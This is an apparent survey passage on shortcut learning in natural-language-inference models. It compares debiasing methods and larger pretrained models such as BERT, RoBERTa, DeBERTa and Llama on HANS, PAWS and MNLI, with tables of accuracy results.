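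The same trained model can keep its ordinary accuracy on MNLI and switch rules when the data change, but someone has to notice the change. Honda and colleagues propose detecting it with the router penalty, which does not need labels. The penalty averaged 0.02 on MNLI's development data and 0.63 on HANS. However, a high value only means that the router treats the inputs in a batch alike. HANS consists of short template sentences with high overlap, and the overlap shortcut gives the right answer on half of them. On FEVER, the penalty was lower on the symmetric pairs than on ordinary data, so a user could not rely on a rise in the penalty to detect a change.

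### Larger pretrained models without debiasing

Changing the pretrained model can raise HANS accuracy as much as any of these methods. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on MNLI and on Quora Question Pairs without debiasing, with five seeds each. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. The last two columns give results from Liu and colleagues, who tested the same four models.

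| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS | HANS, second study | General score, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.5 ± 0.1 | 62.5 ± 3.4 | 36.1 ± 0.8 | 63.8 | 58.0 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 ± 0.2 | 71.4 ± 0.6 | 40.1 ± 1.8 | 70.4 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 42.6 ± 1.9 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 ± 0.1 | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 39.5 ± 4.8 | 80.0 | 66.1 |

RoBERTa-base scores higher on HANS than every debiased BERT-base in the first table. It also improves on MNLI and on the general score, which product-of-experts lowered, and it doesn't require identifying a shortcut or training a second model. A BERT-base trained from random weights scored 49.9% on HANS, so the entire gain over chance comes from pretraining.

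Accuracy improved much less on PAWS than on HANS. Tu and colleagues suggest that the number of counterexamples and their difficulty both matter. Quora Question Pairs contains only 247 non-paraphrases with exactly the same words in both questions, and PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on examples from each challenge set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but the models struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS even with almost 12,000 training examples.

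Higher MNLI accuracy does not guarantee a high HANS score. Honda and colleagues trained their mixture on DeBERTa-v3-large, which reached 91.8% on MNLI but only 66.3% on HANS with the router's weights. The worst-case rule raised the HANS score to 74.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Debiasing can therefore still help a larger model, though this result varies too much to show by how much.

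Other tests on stronger models found smaller gains, as *UNMASK* did with RoBERTa. In *EDGE* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 on SNLI with LoRA. On HANS, RoBERTa scored 64.5% with ordinary training, 65.0% with reweighting and 63.8% with the learned mixin. GPT-2 scored 58.5%, 59.0% and 58.0%, respectively.

EDGE, the paper's own method, estimates which part of each training update strengthens shortcuts, then removes that part. It scored 65.2% with RoBERTa and 60.0% with GPT-2. None of these differences exceeds 1.5 points, and the paper reports no standard deviations. LoRA may limit what debiasing can change, but the experiment also used SNLI instead of MNLI, so the cause is unclear.

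Models with billions of parameters can still learn shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with different proportions of spurious examples. On one instruction-following task, raising the proportion from 10% to 90% lowered average accuracy after preference training (DPO) from 40.1% to 37.1%. The largest model lost 4.2 points and the smallest 1.6. These differences are small and come from a single task, but they give no sign that size alone solves the problem.

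Sun and Troitskii's weight editing reduced reliance on shortcuts in fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters. The HANS scores above for product-of-experts and kernel whitening come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters, so it is unclear whether either method would help a much larger model fine-tuned on MNLI.

Prompted models need a separate test. A model that answers from instructions alone does not learn MNLI's shortcuts through fine-tuning, so these methods have no biased training run to correct. Its pretraining data may also include HANS, which has been public since 2019. A high HANS score from a prompted model would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning on a biased dataset.
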